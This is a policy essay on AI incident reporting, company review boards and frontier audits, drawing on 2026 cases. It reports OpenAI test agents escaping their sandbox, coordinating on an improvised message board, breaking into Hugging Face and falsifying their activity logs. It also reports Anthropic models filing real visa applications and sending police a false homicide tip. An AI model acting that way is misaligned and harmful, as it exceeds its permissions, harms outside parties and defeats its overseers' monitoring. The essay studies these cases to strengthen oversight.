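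The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines as two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Other harms have a 15-day limit. Companies must include related near misses when they report a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own. Failing to report can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance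 reporting serious AI incidents*.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes FRONTIER, a July 2026 bill that would require incident reports and independent audits, and would override some state laws.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that were stuck on the test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, though nobody had told them to attack an outside company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

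The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an investigation. They fix the problems they find, and the tests resume. The leaders of this response do not know how significant the message board is.
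- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which has stopped the intrusion, announces it without knowing who was responsible. It has already reported the attack to law enforcement.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a technical report. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, publish an independent analysis.

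Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. Hugging Face had to discover and announce it. Hugging Face was in a worse position than the FAA in 1974, because OpenAI had the early warning but had not passed it on even to its own security leaders. A law requiring companies to report near misses would not have helped unless somebody at OpenAI had recognized the events of May as a near miss.

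California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The agents had not injured anyone. Deception can be reportable under the law even without injury, and the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. New York's reporting duty was not yet in force.

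OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have been 25 July. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One uncertainty is the scope of an exemption for research and testing before a product goes on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

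OpenAI seems to have interpreted its reporting duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on two other episodes. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, outside researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

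Neither California nor the EU required an independent investigation. METR and Redwood investigated because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July and Mission Local as 26 June to 13 July, but neither period includes May. The two groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident, which are the questions a regulator would most want answered.

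Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI found its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior behind the breach. Any developer that trains agents in a similar way would want to know about this finding.

The EU AI Office has since decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The requests also cover an incident in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases.

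### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed several smaller incidents in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

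In the second, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of about two months.

The visa applications are a control incident under the federal definition because the model left the practice environment without being instructed to. Under a definition based on harm, they are at most a near miss. California's law would not require a report of either episode because nobody was hurt.

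The police tip exposes a different weakness, which would remain even if the law covered every control incident. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can discover incidents late, or never, without missing the deadline. The FAA's stricter rule requires pilots to report within ten days of a violation or of the date when they "became aware or should have been aware" of it. A similar clause for AI would require someone to decide how quickly a competent developer would have noticed a false tip among its agents' actions, but it would give developers a reason to monitor their agents more closely.

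In response to Anthropic's disclosures, the White House said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its new task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The three agencies published their voluntary guidance the next day.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to legislators. Most respond to something that went wrong in these cases.

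1. **Include near misses.** OpenAI staff saw agents misbehave about six weeks before the breach.
2. **Include training, testing and internal use.** OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, and the Anthropic model that filed the visa applications was also in testing.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.** OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could examine.
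4. **Make it easier to trace an action to an agent.** Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it.
5. **Specify what data developers must keep.**
6. **Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbors**, which are legal protections for those who report.
7. **Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons.** OpenAI's repairs of early July did not stop agents from getting out again within days.

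In July, just after OpenAI's role became public, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also called for better rules on sharing information.

The case for the second recommendation is especially strong, because a developer's most capable models may spend months in training and testing before anyone outside can use them. The first needs more care. NASA's system had 28 staff in 2018, after a year in which it received 94,302 reports, and its budget had not grown since 1997. A single AI test can involve more than a thousand agents, each of which may try to exceed its limits many times. If every blocked attempt counts as a near miss, even companies that report honestly could overwhelm a regulator. The federal guidance asks companies to set criteria and severity scores in advance. Reporting laws would need something similar, such as requiring individual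 reports only when an agent gets past a safeguard, and totals for blocked attempts.

### Lawsuits and safe harbors

The main objection to candid reporting is that it helps a company's opponents in court. Hoefer points out that a good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. The danger is real, since California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. A company that expects lawsuits may let its lawyers write the report and reveal as little as the law allows. It may even avoid looking into an incident closely so that it has less to reveal.

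*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes legal safe harbors. Legislators could design these safe harbors in at least three ways, with very different consequences.

| What the safe harbor does | Existing example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator waives its own penalty | Pilots who report to NASA | The public, if the waiver weakens deterrence |
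| Courts may not use the report as evidence, but victims can prove the facts in other ways | American hospitals' confidential safety reports, under a law of 2005 | Victims, who must find other evidence |
| The company is not liable for the event it reported | None in the systems described here | Victims, who lose their claim |

Aviation's record supports the first design, with some uncertainty. Pilots sent the FAA no reports in 1975, and soon after they were sending NASA about 400 a month. But the FAA strengthened its promise of immunity when the recipient changed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. NASA's system also doesn't protect against private lawsuits, so it doesn't resolve Hoefer's objection, which is largely about plaintiffs.

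The second design does answer it. A hospital patient's lawyer can obtain the medical records but not the confidential analysis of what went wrong. The AI equivalent would protect a company's report and its analysis of causes, but victims could still demand the original logs. This works only if the company has kept the logs, so a legislature that adopts GovAI's sixth recommendation also needs the fifth. The third design goes too far. Under it, Hugging Face would have had to pay for the damage another company's agents did, because that company had admitted it.

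Any safe harbor needs conditions, or a company could report every failure simply to gain protection. The FAA's conditions adapt fairly well to AI. A developer could lose its protection if it acted deliberately or recklessly, reported late, or had not fixed a similar earlier failure. Serious harm could fall outside the safe harbor, as accidents do in aviation. Developers would then have to report serious incidents without special protection, but would be protected when reporting near misses, where regulators depend most on their candor.

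Anonymity is harder to copy. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report that agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models would have revealed which company was involved. Individuals may be easier to protect than companies. Employees could report to a neutral body that removes their names, combines their reports with those from other developers, and issues warnings without identifying the source. The OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May would then have had somewhere else to report it, provided they realized it mattered.

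## Review boards inside companies

A report of a near miss does little good until people with authority discuss it. Shneiderman therefore recommends a standing board that examines plans and meets monthly to review failures and near misses. He models it on hospitals, where doctors have held such meetings for about a century.

### How a hospital reviews a case

Doctors call the meeting a morbidity and mortality conference, where "morbidity" means complications. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review of 38 articles, found that surgical departments mostly met weekly and medical ones monthly. Sessions usually last 60 to 90 minutes. Traditionally only one specialty attended, but some hospitals now invite everyone involved in an operation, including anesthesiologists and nurses, and sometimes administrators as well.

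Suppose a patient bleeds after a routine operation and needs a second one. Practice varies, but a well-run conference would handle the case roughly like this:

1. A senior doctor or risk manager selects the case, and someone reconstructs what happened.
2. A doctor who treated the patient, often a trainee, presents the events in order, along with relevant research and the department's own complication figures.
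3. A moderator leads the discussion and steers it away from blame. The group might learn that a nurse saw the patient's blood pressure falling but did not know which surgeon to call.
4. The group agrees on a change, such as a clearer call list, and gives one person a deadline for making it. A quality committee checks that it happens.

*The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) reports that hospitals often neglect the last step. Many conferences also concentrate on individual mistakes. One children's surgery department restructured its meetings to look for faults in the system and still classified 79% of failures as individual. Having a trainee present the case is also risky, because the trainee's career depends on other people in the room.

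At the Dutch hospital where de Vos and colleagues work, surgical teams meet weekly to review every patient who went home in the past week, including those who did well, and then every case scheduled for the next week. An AI company could review last month's near misses and next month's launches in the same way. At OpenAI, security staff might have learned about the message board at such a meeting, weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, if someone had thought the case worth presenting.

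### Do the conferences help patients?

De Vos and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that the conferences achieve their aims. Complication rates depend on so much else that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of the conferences. *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) searched for studies of conferences on surgical care that brought together several professions or specialties. It found seven, none with a control group.

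After one hospital adopted a structured format, the share of complications that most participants considered avoidable rose from 23% to 54%. This measures participants' opinions, and the number of patients harmed may not have changed. Another hospital started 23 improvement projects in 21 months and completed 15. A third hospital's heart surgery rating rose from one star to three after it introduced monthly conferences, though these were part of a larger improvement project.

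The conferences do produce changes, but nobody has shown how much those changes help patients. An AI company may still have reason enough to try the conferences, since they take a few hours of staff time a month, but these results don't give a regulator reason to accept the conferences as evidence of safety.

### Approval before the work starts

Research ethics boards review studies on people before anyone takes part. Congress required them in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Federal rules require each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits. It can require changes or reject the study, and the institution's officials cannot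 overrule a rejection.

These powers are much stronger than those of a hospital conference, but under the rules, boards are also supposed to ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. If researchers pay 200 people to argue about politics with a persuasive chatbot, the board considers whether the conversations could harm those 200 people, but not how the chatbot could affect an election. Stanford University created a separate panel for such questions in 2020. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must describe their project's risks to society, and they get no money until the panel has finished its review.

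There is little evidence on outcomes here either. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on American ethics boards and found a lot about how the boards differed but very little about whether they protected participants.

Companies can usually experiment on their own customers without an ethics board, because US federal rules mainly cover publicly funded research and trials of medical products. In 2012 Facebook changed the mix of happy and sad posts in the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed what they posted. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the study, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment. The published results caused an outcry in 2014, and Facebook then set up its own review panel.

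### Reviews at Google, Microsoft and Axon

Shneiderman cites Google, Microsoft and Facebook as companies with internal reviews of AI systems. Two of them have turned down business after such reviews. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on the advice of Aether, its internal committee on AI ethics. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had refused to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion about racial and gender bias. Google's reviewers had also blocked new features for analyzing people's emotions.

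Google had less success with outsiders. In March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google canceled the council after about nine days, before it had met. Google had chosen the members itself and given them no power to decide anything, so when people objected to its choices, it had few other grounds for defending the council.

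The AI ethics board that advised Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, influenced the company's decisions, but Axon could easily ignore it. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones anyway. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had no veto. Its members could embarrass the company by resigning, but they could do so only once. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

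### Safety committees at frontier developers

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and it became a committee of the board of directors, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* reported that the committee would have the power to stop the release of a model over safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed that power in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it restructured its business.

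The public can't tell whether the committee has used this power. Kolter declined to say in November 2025, citing confidentiality. A March 2026 essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that the committee's decisions are not public and that the committee did not prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution. That is weak evidence of failure, since the committee may have asked for changes or never considered the features. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to criticize a bad committee or credit a good one.

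An earlier body, the Deployment Safety Board, had trouble getting accurate information. OpenAI and Microsoft ran it jointly to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, it turned out that the board had approved only one. Microsoft also tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's knowledge or approval.

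Even a board with full legal authority may be unable to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that a lab's public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. OpenAI's directors were formally independent, but the company could not function without the people who sided with Altman.

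Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board of directors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it through powers that are poorly understood. At Google DeepMind, a Responsibility and Safety Council of senior staff checks projects against Google's AI principles. Google can rewrite those principles, and in February 2025 it deleted a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance with a White House accord by 31 January 2027.

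### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta went further than other companies in creating a separate body. Its Oversight Board of outside experts hears disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an independent trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million three years later, according to the Sun Journal. The board's rulings on individual posts bind even Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but its policy recommendations are only advisory.

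By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the board says Meta has fully or partly adopted 75% of its recommendations. It also complains that Meta spent more than two years assessing whether a few of them were feasible.

The board cannot review some of Meta's most important choices. *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future* lists political advertising and the ranking of posts in people's feeds among the exclusions, and questions whether the 12 to 16 decisions a year it counted could have much effect on so large a platform. Meta can also change the rules the board applies. It loosened its hate speech policy in January 2025, and the board could only complain afterward that Meta had acted hastily.

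Several members think AI companies should learn from this experience. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Suzanne Nossel (2026) uses it to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would be tempted to steer toward the Sirens. A company that creates its own overseer is in a similar position, and the arrangement fails if the company can free itself from the oversight.

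Yoshino and Lemos, who also sit on the Oversight Board, describe what would stop a company from undoing its commitment to independent review. The company could not take back the review board's funding. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. They would come from many parts of the world and control who joins them. They would judge the company by standards it can't change for convenience, such as human rights law, and publish their reasons. Some of their decisions would bind the company, and it would have to respond publicly to the rest. The Oversight Board repeated parts of this in an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). Sina Finance (2026) summarizes the letter's demands as diverse membership, independence from the companies and not working in isolation.

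The members of Meta's Oversight Board have an interest in this advice, because the board would like to work for other companies. Meta had declined to move forward with that plan as of April 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. The members' conditions are still sensible, and the board doesn't fully meet them because it depends on Meta for future funding.

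AI safety would also test this kind of board in a way that social media did not. Meta can restore a post a month after deleting it. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't undo what the model has already done, or recall copies if it has published the model for anyone to download. A board for AI would therefore have to rule before the release, often within days, on technical evidence that the company produced.

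### Who sits, what they see and what they can stop

| Body | Members | Power | If the body does nothing | Who learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital conference | Clinical staff | Recommends changes | Practice continues as before | Those present, sometimes the whole hospital |
| Research ethics board | At least five people, one with no other tie to the institution | Refuses or suspends a study | The study cannot start | The researchers and their institution |
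| OpenAI's safety committee | Company directors | Halts a release | The release can go ahead | The company |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outside experts | Overrules Meta on single posts | Meta's decision stands | The public |

The fourth column may matter most for a frontier developer. A committee that has to intervene to stop a launch must do so after the date has been announced, while rivals are close behind and colleagues are waiting. If the launch needs the committee's written approval, the executives have to persuade the committee, which gives them a reason to send it the test results early. Green's rule for government algorithms similarly keeps a system out of use until the evidence is available.

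Employees on a review board know where the problems are but depend on the company for their pay. Outsiders can speak more freely but see mostly what the company chooses to show them, and de Vos and colleagues warn that their presence may make staff less open. Shneiderman recommends that one board examine both failures and plans, but a frontier developer probably needs a separate group for each. Engineers will discuss their own near misses more candidly in a confidential meeting of colleagues. The group that approves launches needs members who can safely say no and who have direct access to the test results and the testers. It should report to the board of directors, because an executive who wants the launch could suppress its objections.

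### Do boards mainly protect reputations?

Critics suspect that companies create boards to look responsible. The title of one law journal article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, makes a similar charge against Meta's board. The label "ethics board" guarantees very little. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines one as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers both Google's powerless council and a committee with a veto.

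The refusals at Microsoft and Google, and Axon's 2019 decision, show that the charge is not always true. But most of what we know about them comes from the companies, which may also have had commercial reasons to refuse. The companies gave up only individual contracts and features, while delaying a flagship model would cost a frontier developer far more. OpenAI's committee has the power to order such a delay, but it keeps its decisions secret.

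A committee that never refuses a product may still be useful, because teams may fix problems before they submit it. Research ethics boards ask for changes far more often than they refuse. Developers could settle much of the argument over whether their committees are useful, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing how many launches the committees reviewed each year, how many they changed or delayed, and how often executives overruled them.

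## External audits of AI developers

Shneiderman wants accounting firms to examine AI projects much as outside firms check company accounts for investors. Without such checks, readers would have to trust developers' own figures on their safety committees, even if developers published them.

### How a financial audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them. Suppose a furniture company reports that its customers owe it £2 million. The auditor can't check every invoice, so they write directly to a sample of customers and ask what they owe. The auditor also tests the company's controls. If two managers must approve every payment above £5,000, the auditor picks some past payments and looks for both approvals.

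Auditors concentrate on errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions. A common rule of thumb puts the limit at about 5% of pre-tax profit. At the end, the auditor gives one of four opinions:

- A clean opinion means that the accounts are fair in all important respects.
- A qualified opinion means that they are fair except for a stated problem.
- An adverse opinion means that they are misleading.
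- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide.

Investors, banks and suppliers can then use the accounts without seeing the invoices behind them. A clean audit opinion gives them "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, and it doesn't cover how well the company is run.

### Enron and the auditor's fee

The usual weakness of this system is that the company pays its own auditor. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost both fees if it had refused to approve the accounts. In late 2001 Enron admitted overstating several years of profits by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt weeks later. A jury convicted Andersen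 of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost completely shut down.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, makes independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and requires the lead partner to change every five years. It also created a board, the PCAOB, to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors. In the PCAOB's 2023 inspections, auditors had failed to gather enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

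The collapse of the accounting firm Andersen was unusual. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites it to show that auditors stake their reputation on every signature, since a single fraud can destroy them. But EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020, and it is still one of the world's four largest accounting firms.

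### From accounts to algorithms

In 2021 Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University, Shneiderman and colleagues from six countries proposed independent audits of AI safety. According to UMIACS, they based the proposal on financial auditing of the kind the US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Companies would assess and audit their AI systems every year, and courts and government agencies could later make the practice compulsory. The team expected the framework to need testing and refinement. The yearly cycle is an obvious difficulty. It suits financial accounts, which cover a year, but a developer may replace its main model several times between audits.

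*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues, focuses on auditors whom the company has not hired, such as academics, journalists and campaigners. Raji had already helped to show what such auditors can achieve. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, and found that it was wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three companies had improved, and Microsoft's error rate for these women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Amazon, which the original test had left out, had an error rate of 31.4%. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but bad publicity seems to have led the three companies to improve their software.

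Those auditors needed only the access any customer had, but a company can revoke even that. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Raji and colleagues therefore want outsiders to have protected access, and a body to oversee the auditors. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable.

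### Auditing the whole company

An auditor with a customer's access would learn nothing about the models that a frontier developer uses only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits based on the developer's confidential information. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and some co-authors work for organizations that could carry them out.

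Their main argument is that auditors should examine a whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- A developer runs many models, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one.
- The company may give the audited model a new tool or relax a filter, which makes the finding out of date.
- Safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out as a series of smaller steps when it works as an agent.
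- The product may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are poorly guarded. A thief could run the model without any safeguards.

The breach of Hugging Face is a good example of the first problem, because an audit of ChatGPT would have missed the agents in OpenAI's internal test.

Auditors would study a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They would look for misuse, unintended behavior, theft, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

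| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of one system, a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; staff who don't follow the documents; any deliberate concealment |
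| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, safety documents, incident and decision records, and interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised chips |
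| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records from the hardware, several independent teams, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, but that levels 3 and 4 would need heavy investment and might not be ready before 2027, if then. At level 2, auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, so a developer whose managers were deceiving people, as Enron's were, could pass.

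If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, in line with financial auditing standards. Otherwise a company could avoid a bad result by withholding the evidence for it.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that it never runs a model capable of breaking into a well-defended computer network without safeguards that prevent such attacks.

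At level 1, a small team gets three weeks to test the company's main model. The model breaks into 12 of 40 practice networks with the safeguards off and none with them on. The team also reads the safety policy and interviews a few managers. The team can conclude that the safeguards stopped every attack it tried on this model during those three weeks.

But the claim was about every model the company runs. For the models it didn't examine, the team has only the company's signed statement. That statement could be false even if the person who signed it was honest, because a research group might have switched off the safeguards for an experiment without telling them.

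At level 4, auditors would also account for the company's computing power. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose tamper-evident hardware records show 40 million chip-hours spent serving customers, 24 million on training, 7 million on known research and half a million idle. The remaining 500,000 chip-hours are unexplained. That is only 0.7% of the total, but it equals about 694 chips running all month, which could be enough to run a hidden model.

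The auditors trace the missing hours to the research group and test its model too. Separate teams check the records, visit data centers at short notice and offer rewards to employees who report unrecorded computing. If they find nothing else, they can say with high confidence that the company ran no other model of this kind without safeguards.

Auditors still could not be certain that their tests had measured what each model can do, because even complete records of its computing would not reveal an ability it held back. Level 4 mainly protects against a dishonest company, so it would also need better tests of the models.

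### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the software.

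New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring software to have it audited for bias, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, but outsiders can't tell, because the law lets employers decide whether their software is covered. In another 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that most companies considered their products exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors.

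The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Most employers in New York never published an audit, so the experience there shows how easily companies can avoid an audit law if they decide for themselves whether it applies to them. It is not evidence that audits can't work. A law that covers every AI developer above a set amount of computing power would be harder to avoid.

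### METR inside Anthropic

METR, which helped investigate the breach of Hugging Face, has examined a frontier developer more closely than any of New York's auditors examined an employer. Its access grew during 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its staff test the companies' most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for failing to support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

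For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it made no redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published five days before that review, announced that METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. It also reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs, and that METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

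The main result so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, conducted about 15 interviews, and studied data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

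One important piece of public evidence on AI progress is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. An outsider with only these figures could believe that the rate of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

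METR had seen much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR disclosed this and listed the types of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check how METR weighed it.

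On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

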